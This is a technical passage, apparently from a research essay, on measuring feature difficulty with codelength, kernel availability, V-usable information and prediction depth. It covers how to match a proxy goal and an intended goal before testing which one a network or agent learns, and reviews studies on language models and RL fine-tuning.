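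When Paren put two features in the same data, the difference was smaller. One feature was fixed at 8 bits and was right 85 percent of the time. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits and was right 50 to 100 percent of the time. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the less predictive one was wrong too, so a network could gain nothing by combining them. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. With less data, the Transformer was slightly better at learning the fixed feature when the varied one was noisy, and the MLP was typically better at learning the varied feature when it was long but reliable.

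This experiment measured accuracy, not which feature the network relied on when features conflicted, and it never combined two equally predictive features. It therefore shows that enough data can overcome a difference in availability when one feature is more predictive, but not which feature a network would rely on when the training data are ambiguous.

The comparison between architectures is also uneven, because at the same width setting the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. Paren chose the sizes so that both would succeed on some features and fail on others. Size alone probably doesn't explain the Transformer's trouble with long features, because an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned 18-bit features from unlimited data, while a Transformer with 40,000 struggled with 8-bit features. But the differences may come partly from the training settings, because the Transformer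 also used dropout, weight decay and a lower learning rate, and the first two can reduce memorization of noise.

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tolerance for noise in a comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. The researchers randomly flipped bits in the training inputs and tested whether the networks had learned the rule that applied to the original bits. When the rule was the majority vote of five bits hidden among 20 or 40, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

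However, the Transformers usually failed when the rule was a random function of a few bits. Peters and colleagues attribute both results to a bias toward functions with low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity is the expected number of single-bit changes that would reverse its answer. With noise, the function that best predicts the training data is often less sensitive than the true rule, but for majority and parity functions the true rule remains the best predictor. Adding noise to lower a feature's predictivity can therefore also change which rule best predicts the training data.

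### Measuring availability with a kernel

Researchers can't set the complexity of features in photographs so precisely, but they can try to measure a comparable quantity. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table K that records, for each pair of examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. If g lists the labels that a feature gives to the examples, its availability is

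A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Availability is high when training on one example helps with others that have the same value of the feature.

The kernel's eigenvectors are independent patterns of labels, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network, the error on each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλτ), where η is the learning rate and τ is the training time. If the proxy matches a pattern with eigenvalue 8 and the intended feature matches one with eigenvalue 2, the proxy is four times as available as the intended feature. By the time the error on the intended feature has halved, the error on the proxy has fallen to a sixteenth of its initial value.

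Lim and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the proxy. The patch became more available as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. The Waterbirds and CelebA results are weaker evidence that availability predicts preferences, because the researchers chose those shortcut labels after inspecting the trained network's predictions, whereas they chose the patch in advance.

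An experimenter could calculate A for two goals before a conflict test, but would need examples in which the goals vary separately, as with the measure of Immer and colleagues. Lim and colleagues also found that a stronger shortcut can prevent the measure from detecting a weaker one. In their analysis of linear networks, a feature with a large eigenvalue doesn't always have the most influence after training, so goals with equal availability may be learned at the same speed but differ in their final influence.

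### Equal complexity is not equal difficulty

A common objection to synthetic features is that two features with the same formal complexity can differ greatly in how hard they are for a network to learn. The functions used by Qiu and colleagues are an example. The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, but for a staircase function it grows only polynomially, so a parity of degree 10 is much harder to learn than a staircase of the same degree.

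Researchers also disagree about which formal measure to use. Paren lists definitions of simplicity based on the number of linear pieces, the frequency of a pattern, the number of parameters, how well a linear probe can decode a feature before training, and the length of the shortest program. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use yet another definition, under which a network is simple if its output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input. The definitions can give very different answers for the same two features:

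| Measure | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the input that matter | 1 | 1 |
| Changes of label along that dimension | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity to single-bit changes | 2 | 6 |
| Relative gradient signal at the start, with 50 input bits | 1 | About 1/2,500 |

Only one dimension matters in both cases because a parity depends only on the sum of its bits. The features match on that measure, but they differ threefold on the next two measures and by a factor of thousands in gradient signal. Paren expects the various measures to agree fairly well outside carefully constructed functions, but matched experiments often use such functions, so experimenters can't count on that agreement.

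Bit length measures difficulty only roughly, even within one family. Even lengths seemed easier than odd ones for both of Paren's architectures, so Paren mostly used even lengths.

Two parities of the same length and predictivity avoid the objection, because they are the same task on different bits. However, they are also the same kind of feature, so they can't show whether networks prefer one kind over another. The pair is still useful as a check on the experiment, because if networks consistently rely on one parity over the other, something other than complexity must be influencing them, such as the position of the bits in the sequence. To study preferences between kinds of feature, an experimenter can compare a parity with a staircase function and adjust their degrees until the single-feature learning curves coincide. The degrees would then usually be unequal, so the experimenter has to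 measure difficulty rather than infer it from degree.

### Toy features and goals

How well these features represent an agent's goals is also uncertain. In most of these datasets, each feature has its own bits, so a network can learn one without processing the other, whereas the colour and shape of an object in a maze occupy the same pixels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be so separate. Paren notes that real data contain many rare cases, while the bit strings in the parity experiments are all equally likely.

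Some evidence suggests that the results apply to more natural data. Qiu and colleagues found similar patterns of learning in Waterbirds, in coloured digits and in images made by joining two pictures. Hermann and colleagues could change which features a network relied on in photographs by the same kinds of manipulation that worked on lists of numbers. The number sequences of Lovering and colleagues and the coloured digits of Marty and colleagues also have features whose difficulty can be adjusted, and both groups compare these features by codelength.

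All of these experiments use classifiers, so they leave out the difficulty of reaching a goal and the time before a reward arrives. An experimenter could add similar synthetic features to the hypothetical room by replacing the square and the star with two short rows of black and white cells on the same tile. One row would mark the rewarded tile by a parity function and the other by a staircase function. During training, both goals would have the same size, location, route and reward, and the experimenter could change the difficulty of either rule without moving anything.

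## Measuring codelength and equating it before the test

A feature's formal complexity doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is for a given network to learn, so an experimenter who wants two equally difficult features has to measure their difficulty. Codelength is a suitable measure because it reflects both how well a classifier learns a feature and how many examples it needs.

### How online codelength works

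*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, treats training a probe as sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, such as a language model's representations of 1,000 sentences. Only the sender has the labels, such as whether each sentence contains a negation. The sender must transmit them to the receiver in as few bits as possible. The two agree in advance on a classifier, its random seed and its training procedure, so they can train identical copies from the same labels.

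With the online code, the sender divides the labels into blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block without using any predictions. If there are K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no feature. This is the uniform rate.
2. Both sides train the classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits: 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1.
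4. Both sides repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels remain.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their inputs),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sender doesn't have to transmit the classifier, since the receiver can reproduce it.

In practice, the experimenter calculates codelength without sending anything, by training the classifier on larger and larger parts of the data, measuring its loss on the next part each time, and adding up the losses. Codelength is therefore roughly the area under a curve of loss against the number of training examples.

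Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter has 1,000 examples labelled for each of three yes-or-no features, and uses blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The costs in bits are:

| Examples in the block | Examples used for training | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 |
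| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 | 600 × 0.3 = 180 | 600 × 0.05 = 30 |
| Total | | 280 | 510 | 280 |

At the uniform rate, each feature would take 1,000 bits. If A is the proxy and B is the intended feature, the relative extractability is 280/510 = 0.55, so the proxy is easier. If C is the intended feature instead, the ratio is 1 and the two features appear matched.

Codelength can show differences that accuracy does not. Voita and Titov trained a probe on the lowest layer of the language model ELMo to predict either real parts of speech or the random labels of a control task. The codelength was 302,000 bits for the random labels and only 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more examples to memorize the random labels. Judged by accuracy alone, the random labels would have seemed easier, at 96.3 percent against 93.7 percent for the real ones.

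### A match at one sample size can fail at another

Features A and C have equal codelengths only at 1,000 examples. The running totals are:

| Examples sent | Feature A | Feature C | C divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 160 | 190 | 1.19 |
| 400 | 220 | 250 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 280 | 280 | 1.00 |
| 2,000, if the last rates continue | 380 | 330 | 0.87 |

A is easier to learn from a few examples, but C is more predictable given enough examples. The early difference could determine which feature a network uses in ambiguous training. After 100 examples, a classifier has made some progress on A and almost none on C, so a network would probably start using A first. Its success with A could then slow its learning of C or prevent it, as in gradient starvation.

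Such reversals also happen with real data. Whitney and colleagues' *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* measured the codelength of part-of-speech labels on three layers of ELMo. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples (885 nats, versus 1,009 and 1,018; a nat is about 1.44 bits) but the longest with 474,838 examples (92,403 nats, versus 52,649 and 65,469). This experiment compares one set of labels on three representations, but the codelength order of two features on one representation could reverse in the same way.

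An experimenter can guard against this by comparing the running totals at the end of every block. If the totals match each time, the codelengths of the individual blocks also match, so the two learning curves coincide at every size measured.

### Choices that change the codelength

Codelength depends on several choices, so a match holds only for a particular way of measuring it.

Codelength can be measured with the model frozen or with all its weights being trained. Voita and Titov left ELMo unchanged and trained a separate probe on its representations, which measures how easily a classifier can read a feature from them. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network, which measures how quickly the network can learn to detect the feature. Training the whole network is better if the ambiguous training will also change all the weights, because results from probes don't always carry over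 to fine-tuning. An agent that learns from scratch has no pretrained representation to probe, so its codelengths should be measured on a network with random starting weights, as Marty and colleagues did.

The experimenter also has to decide which cells of the two-by-two table to compare. The codelength of the intended feature can come from separating "intended only" from "neither", where the proxy is always absent, or "both" from "proxy only", where it is always present. Lovering and colleagues had to use "both" and "proxy only" for English sentences, because sentences with only the intended feature were often hard to generate. They compared the two methods on sequences of ten numbers (codelengths in thousands of bits):

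| Intended feature | Both vs. proxy only | Intended only vs. neither |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 194 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 | 249 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 607 |

The order of difficulty is the same either way, which was enough for their purposes but isn't enough for matching, because the codelength of the last feature differs by about 50 percent. Marty and colleagues avoid choosing between cells by randomly shuffling every property of the images except the one they are measuring, so the other feature is present in some examples and absent in others. This makes the comparison fairer because both features then have the same kind of background.

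Block sizes affect the codelength because the sender can't benefit from learning within a block. If the experimenter in the invented example had used blocks of 400 and 600, A would have taken 460 bits and C 430, so C would seem slightly easier. With blocks of 100 and 900, A would have taken 640 bits and C 910, so C would seem much harder, even though the learning curves are the same. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, with endpoints that start at 0.1 percent of the data and roughly double each time. This tracks early learning closely and takes little computation, because the ten classifiers together train on about as many examples as one pass through the full dataset.

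*What they do when in doubt* (2020) instead uses description length to compare two candidate rules directly. In the simplest version, the sender transmits the training labels in one block, then the labels that one of the rules gives to new examples. The code for the new labels is short if the trained network already follows that rule. This measures the network's preference, so using it to match two goals for difficulty would be circular.

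The order of the examples and the random seed add noise to the measured codelength. In Voita and Titov's experiments, changing the seed could change which of ELMo's upper two layers had the higher accuracy, while their codelengths stayed well apart. But those codelengths differed by about 20 percent (96,000 and 115,000 bits) and were measured on 950,000 labelled words. Whitney and colleagues warn that codelength can vary greatly with the order of examples in a small dataset. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. Marty and colleagues, for example, used 10 runs for each dataset of up to 500 examples and 3 for each larger one.

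Overfitting can push the total codelength above that of the uniform code. A classifier trained on a small block may become confident about patterns that occurred by chance, and each label it confidently gets wrong takes many bits to encode. If it is right 70 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99 percent, it uses 2 bits per label, twice the uniform rate. If it gave the same answers a probability of 70 percent, matching its accuracy, it would use 0.88 bits. Lovering and colleagues found this problem in their number sequences. Sending 200,000 labels at the uniform rate takes 200,000 bits, but two of the four intended features took more, including matching first and last numbers, which took the 398,000 bits.

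A total codelength above the uniform rate partly measures overconfidence, so it is a poor basis for matching the goals. The experimenter can stop training earlier on small blocks, or let the sender use the uniform code for any block where the classifier does worse than guessing. The second option adds one bit per block to tell the receiver which code is in use.

### A procedure for matching two features

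The following procedure combines methods from these studies with standard statistical practice, but none of the studies followed all of it.

1. Before measuring anything, decide how far apart the two codelengths may be and how many networks to train.
2. Measure both features using the network that will take the conflict test, on examples in which the features vary independently.
3. Adjust one feature until the codelengths are about equal.
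4. Fix the design, then measure both features again on fresh examples with new seeds.
5. Compare the codelengths at several sample sizes, up to the size of the ambiguous training set.
6. Train many networks on the ambiguous data and give each one the conflict test.
7. Repeat the match for every other model size or architecture.

The adjustment in step 3 should make a feature easier or harder without changing what kind of feature it is or how often it is right. Marty and colleagues added such an adjustable feature to images of handwritten digits by replacing the last column of pixels with a pattern from one of two banks, each containing K random patterns. A network can tell the banks apart only by memorizing the patterns, so the feature gets harder as K grows. They varied K from 1 to 100, which would allow fairly fine adjustments.

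In the hypothetical room with the red square and the small star, the experimenter could change the size of the star. Suppose the square takes 280 bits, and the star takes 510 bits when it is 6 pixels wide, 390 at 8 pixels, 300 at 10 and 250 at 12. A width of 11 pixels should then give a close match. Changing the star's size equalizes only how hard the marks are to detect and recognise, so the experimenter would still need single-goal runs to check the routes and rewards.

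New measurements are necessary because the selection in step 3 depends partly on random error. If the experimenter tries twenty sizes and keeps the one whose measured codelength is closest to 280 bits, random error probably helped make it look close, and a new measurement won't share that error.

### Setting the tolerance

How close the codelengths must be depends on the learner's sensitivity b and on the smallest preference worth detecting. In the formula for the choice between two goals, a mismatch adds b · ln(MDL(t)/MDL(s)) to the log-odds of following the proxy. Suppose the intended feature t takes 10 percent more bits than the proxy s and the learner has no residual preference. With b = 1, the learner follows the proxy 52 percent of the time, which would hardly matter. With b = 5, the figure is 62 percent, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a real preference. Limiting the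 mismatch to 2 percent would reduce this to about 52 percent.

To estimate b, which is unknown at the start, the experimenter could run a small conflict test on some of the mismatched versions from step 3. The experimenter would have to do these runs before setting the final tolerance and should not count them toward the main result.

The experimenter should use an equivalence test to check that two codelengths match. This means calculating a confidence interval for ln(MDL(t)/MDL(s)) and accepting the match only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. As with learning curves, finding no significant difference between the codelengths doesn't establish a match.

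Suppose codelengths vary between runs with a standard deviation of 7 percent, and the tolerance is 10 percent, or 0.095 on the logarithmic scale. With 5 runs per feature, the 90 percent interval extends about 0.084 on either side of the measured difference, so the match passes only if the averages are within about 1 percent of each other. With 20 runs per feature, the interval extends about 0.038 on either side, and the match can pass with averages that differ by almost 6 percent. More runs therefore make it easier to accept a good match, whereas they would make it harder if the criterion were the absence of a significant difference.

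### How many networks to test

In step 6, training more networks matters more than running more test cases on each one, because networks that differ only in their seeds can have opposite preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this in their maze agents.

If each network follows one goal consistently, it contributes a single observation, like one coin toss. Detecting a 60 percent preference for the proxy would then take about 200 networks, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A 55 percent preference would take about 780. Training that many networks is practical for small maze agents but probably not for large language models, where experimenters may be able to detect only strong preferences.

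The estimate of the residual preference should also include the uncertainty in the match. Suppose 120 of 200 networks follow the proxy, and the average codelengths are equal but come from 20 runs each. The uncertainty in the choices and in the codelengths combine as

SE(a)² = SE(choice)² + b² · SE(ln ratio)².

With b = 1, the standard error is 0.15, almost all of it from the choices, and the 95 percent interval for proxy choices is 53 to 67 percent. With b = 5, the standard error is 0.18 and the interval widens to 51 to 68 percent. For a very sensitive learner, more measurements of codelength can therefore be as useful as more conflict tests. The calculation treats b as known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

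### Rematching at each model size

Goals matched in codelength for one model aren't necessarily matched for another. In one of Lovering and colleagues' datasets, detecting whether a verb agreed with its subject took 113 bits for BERT and 463 bits for GPT-2. Unless the proxy's codelength also grew about fourfold, a pair matched for BERT would be mismatched for GPT-2.

The ratio between two features' codelengths can also change with the amount of pretraining. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured codelengths for versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text and found that they fell sooner for syntactic features than for other kinds. Marty and colleagues suggest that such changes occur because a pretrained model already has some of the information it would otherwise need to learn a feature, so it can learn complex features from less data.

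Without rematching, an experimenter could mistake a change in difficulty for a change in preference. Suppose two features are matched for a small model, and neither it nor a large model has any residual preference. If b = 1 and the intended feature takes half as many bits as the proxy for the large model, the small model follows the proxy 50 percent of the time and the large model 33 percent. Larger models would appear to favour the intended kind of goal, but the difference would disappear after rematching.

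Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, fine-tuned a small and a large version of GPT-2. To match codelengths in their experiment, the experimenter would have to measure them separately on each model. The experimenter should also test every model on one unchanged pair of features, because rematched pairs show how the preference that remains after matching changes with model size, but not how the total preference changes.

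### Surplus and excess description length

Surplus description length, which is codelength without the unavoidable bits, counts only the loss above a tolerance ε. Whitney and colleagues define it as

SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. They also define the ε sample complexity, which is the smallest n at which the loss falls to ε. Once a classifier reaches ε, adding data changes neither measure. If it never does, both can only give a lower bound, which warns the experimenter that the data are insufficient. For example, all three of the representations of handwritten digits that they compared yielded only lower bounds with 60 examples, although ordinary codelength ranked them anyway. That ranking changed with 31,936 examples.

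Calculating the surplus above the best possible loss requires knowing that loss, which experimenters usually don't. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the loss that the final model achieves on test data:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test.

They developed the measure to study how much predictive information a language model absorbs during fine-tuning. It requires only the final test loss and the losses from the first pass through the data, with each batch's loss recorded before the model trains on it. It therefore takes much less compute than retraining a network for every block, which takes so much that Marty and colleagues restricted their study to small networks and simple images.

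A low excess description length can mean that a feature is easy or that the model failed to learn it. Donoway and colleagues show that excess description length is near zero for random labels, because the final model predicts new labels no better than the initial model did. It can be negative if training continues long enough to make predictions worse. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* found a similar effect when it divided codelength into a part for the data and a part for the probe. The probe's part was generally smallest for models with no pretraining, since the probe could barely learn the features. Experimenters who match features on excess description length should therefore also check that the classifier learns both features well.

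### V-usable information

V-usable information measures how much a particular family of models, V, can learn about the labels from the inputs. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, explain it with the example of encrypted text. Encryption removes no information about whether a sentence is positive or negative, but it makes that information useless to a model that can't decrypt the text. The definition is

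I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that a model in the family can achieve without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with it. The experimenter has to train only two models, one on the real inputs and one on blank ones. The result is in bits, so it is comparable between datasets and between models.

This measure has the same weakness for matching as final accuracy, since two features that a network eventually learns perfectly both score about 1 bit, however many examples each one takes to learn. It is also sensitive to overfitting. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through a dataset, the measure was lowest by the end, although test accuracy had declined only slightly.

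The version for individual examples may be more useful because it could reveal a mismatch that averages hide. For an input x with label y, it is the gain in log-probability from seeing the input, log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y), where g′ is the model trained on real inputs and g is the one trained on blank ones. With two balanced labels, an example scores 0.85 bits if g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and −1.3 bits if it gives 0.2. Suppose the star is obvious in half the rooms and hidden by furniture in the rest. Its average difficulty may equal that of a square that is moderately visible in every room, but the two would give an agent very different opportunities to learn.

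The measures can disagree even about the invented features A and C. The following values assume balanced labels and a final loss equal to the cost per label in the last block:

| Measure | Feature A | Feature C | Apparently easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength at 200 examples | 160 bits | 190 bits | A |
| Codelength at 1,000 examples | 280 bits | 280 bits | Neither |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.3 | 100 bits | 130 bits | A |
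| Excess description length | 180 bits | 230 bits | A |
| Examples needed to reach a loss of 0.3 | 200 | 200 | Neither |
| V-usable information | 0.90 bits | 0.95 bits | C |

The disagreement comes from the shapes of the learning curves. If the curves were identical, every measure in the table would give the same value for both features.

### Prediction depth

Prediction depth measures an example's difficulty by how many layers a network needs to settle on its answer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) classify an input at each layer of a trained network using the 30 training examples with the most similar representations at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this classification and all later ones agree with the network's final answer. Depths were similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across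 architectures. On average, networks learned examples with smaller depths earlier in training.

Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, used the average depth to compare a proxy with an intended feature. They joined two pictures, one above the other, so that both predicted the label perfectly in training. The lower picture was the intended feature and the upper one the proxy. They then blanked out the upper picture and measured how well the network could classify the lower one, where guessing would give 50 percent:

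| Proxy (depth) | Intended feature (depth) | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

The networks relied on whichever picture had the smaller depth, and replacing an easy proxy with a hard one changed which picture they used. In the last row, where the depths were closest, the result was less clear and varied by about 20 percentage points over four runs. None of the pairs had equal depths, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when depth is matched. Depth is also a coarse measure, because two features can become recognisable at the same layer and still take very different numbers of examples to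 learn.

### How strongly a network represents each feature

Training a network on both features and measuring how strongly its internal representations carry each one looks like an unreliable substitute for measuring codelength. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of a list of bits, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one, with perfect accuracy on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

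The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature such as XOR in several ways, which contributes to the gap by spreading the feature over more dimensions of the representation. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and for features that differ in how common they are rather than how complex.

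The network in this experiment had to report both features, so the tenfold difference in variance does not show which one it would follow in a conflict test. Matching features by variance would not ensure that they influence behaviour equally. The result also suggests a problem with prediction depth in networks that have learned two features at once. Prediction depth uses classifiers that compare representations by similarity, and a feature with 5 percent of the variance has little effect on that similarity. The hard feature could therefore seem to need more layers than it does, even when a linear probe could read it from an earlier layer.

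Codelength from a frozen probe depends less on variance, but it can still reflect how earlier training changed the representation. If the experimenter measures it after ambiguous training, the feature that the network learned to use may have become easier to extract because the network used it. The experimenter should therefore measure both codelengths on the network before that training begins.

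## Whether codelength predicts which goal is learned

Matching two goals on codelength is only useful if codelength affects which goal a network learns. Three studies have tested this by measuring the codelengths of competing features separately, then training networks on data where the features usually agree. All three found that networks tend to use the feature with the shorter codelength, at least until the data contain enough evidence favoring the other. But the studies compare features whose codelengths differ by varying amounts and never match them. They are therefore better evidence about how strongly networks respond to relative difficulty than about any preference that remains when difficulty is equal.

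### Number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small LSTM network on an artificial task, sorting lists of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000 into two classes. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature was one of four rules, such as "the first and last numbers are equal". They started with 200,000 ambiguous training lists, half with both features and half with neither, then replaced between 0.1 and 50 percent of them with lists that had the proxy but not the intended feature. This percentage is called the counterevidence rate because each replacement is evidence against using the proxy.

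They expected networks to need less counterevidence when the relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t), was higher. The results agreed, but the ratios were extreme, at 1.26 for one rule and 0.001 to 0.002 for the other three. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which had the high ratio, the network made no errors with a counterevidence rate of 0.1 percent, or 200 lists. With the hardest of the other three rules, matching first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when much of the training data was counterevidence.

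No pair fell between 0.002 and 1.26, a gap of about 600-fold. The experiment therefore shows that a very large difference in difficulty matters, but not whether a twofold difference does.

The pair with a ratio of 1.26 is probably more closely matched than that. Finding a 1 and finding a 2 are the same task with a different symbol, so the true ratio should be 1. Much of the discrepancy seems to come from the examples used for measurement, since the ratio falls to 1.06 when each feature's codelength is measured on examples without the other feature. The result for this pair shows that very little counterevidence can determine which goal is learned when the two are equally difficult.

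### Twenty grammar datasets

Lovering and colleagues then tested pre-trained language models on pairs with a wider spread of ratios. The models had to separate grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended feature was always a rule of grammar. One rule was that verbs agree with their subjects, and another was that words like "ever" need a suitable context, as in "no girl ever played" but not "a girl ever played". The third concerned sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The proxies were simpler properties that went with grammatical sentences in training, such as greater length, the present tense or a particular word.

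Combining these rules and proxies gave 20 datasets of 2,000 sentences each. For each dataset, the researchers found the lowest counterevidence rate at which a model scored above 0.99 on the test, using the F-score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. They then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and several measures of difficulty:

| Model | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Difference MDL(s) − MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
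|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the ratio column mean that models needed less counterevidence when the intended feature was easier relative to the proxy. When it was much easier, they followed it even when the training data was fully ambiguous. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature in isolation, so they didn't use proxies because they were unable to learn the intended features. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20, which makes its results harder to interpret.

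These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 datasets. Rough 95 percent intervals are −0.57 to −0.93 for BERT and −0.05 to −0.78 for GPT-2. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the datasets as independent although all 20 rely on the same three rules of grammar.

For most models, the proxy's codelength alone predicted the results nearly as well as the ratio did. This may be because the proxies varied more in difficulty than the intended features. For BERT, the intended features took between 93 and 443 bits, while the proxies ranged from under 100 bits to more than 1,900. The intended feature's difficulty therefore had less opportunity to affect the results.

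The correlations also depend on how the researchers measured difficulty. When they used the area under the validation loss curve, which is closely related to codelength, the correlation for the ratio strengthened to −0.81 for T5, weakened to −0.64 for BERT and was close to zero (0.02) for the LSTM.

Some of the correlation could come from an overlap between the two measurements. Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature's codelength by training models to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the proxy. A model learns the same distinction from counterexamples, so it should need more of them when the codelength is long, regardless of which feature it tends to use. But the intended feature's codelength alone was only weakly related to the counterevidence needed, so this overlap can't explain most of the result.

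A more serious limitation is that the test contained no sentences with only the intended feature, so a model that required both features would have passed. The threshold therefore marks when a model stopped relying on the proxy alone, not necessarily when it adopted the intended feature.

Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not established a causal relationship. Features with short codelengths can differ from others in many ways. For example, a word that always starts a sentence is easy to extract, but a model might favour it because of its position.

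### Reinforcement learning on film reviews

Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same relationship holds when a model learns from rewards, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a goal. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a film review and had it write the continuation. If the opening had the intended feature, the model earned a reward for writing positive text, and otherwise for writing negative text. A separate model scored how positive the review was. The researchers added short prefixes to the openings to create the features, and measured codelengths before the reinforcement learning:

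| Intended feature | Proxy | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counterevidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed after the proxy | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed before the proxy | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

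The last column gives the lowest rate at which the model earned a high reward on openings with only the proxy. The order of the tasks fits the hypothesis perfectly, but the evidence for part of that order is weak. The ratios 0.57 and 0.65 each have an uncertainty of about 0.05, so those two tasks might belong in the opposite order. The two tasks also needed very different amounts of counterevidence despite their similar ratios.

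The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. GPT-2 relied on the dash when it was the intended feature, and needed a lot of counterevidence to stop relying on it when it was the proxy. Difficulty would explain both results, since the dash is more than five times as easy by codelength. But so would a bias toward punctuation over counting, because swapping the features' roles doesn't change which one is easier.

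The 50 percent figure in the top row probably overstates what the model learned. At that rate, half of the openings have only the proxy and another quarter have neither feature, so a model that ignores both features and always writes negative reviews is right 75 percent of the time. Such a model also earns full reward on openings with only the proxy. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to always write negative reviews, because its reward on openings with both features dropped sharply.

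Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on openings with neither feature. They argue that this reflects normal practice, since developers would not keep a model that had not learned a good policy. But a model that always writes negative reviews would pass this filter, because negative text is correct when neither feature is present. Discarding runs could also distort the comparison between tasks if training failed more often on some than on others.

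In the rating task, more counterevidence raised the reward on openings with only the intended feature, but it did not in most of the other tasks. The models may have learned to recognise the three types of opening in the training data separately, without learning a rule that also covered this fourth type.

The researchers also trained the larger version of GPT-2 and found a similar relationship. They lacked the hardware to measure its codelengths, so they used the smaller model's instead. The result therefore shows that the large model tends to rely on features that are easy for the small one, but not how well the large model's own codelengths would predict which features it relies on.

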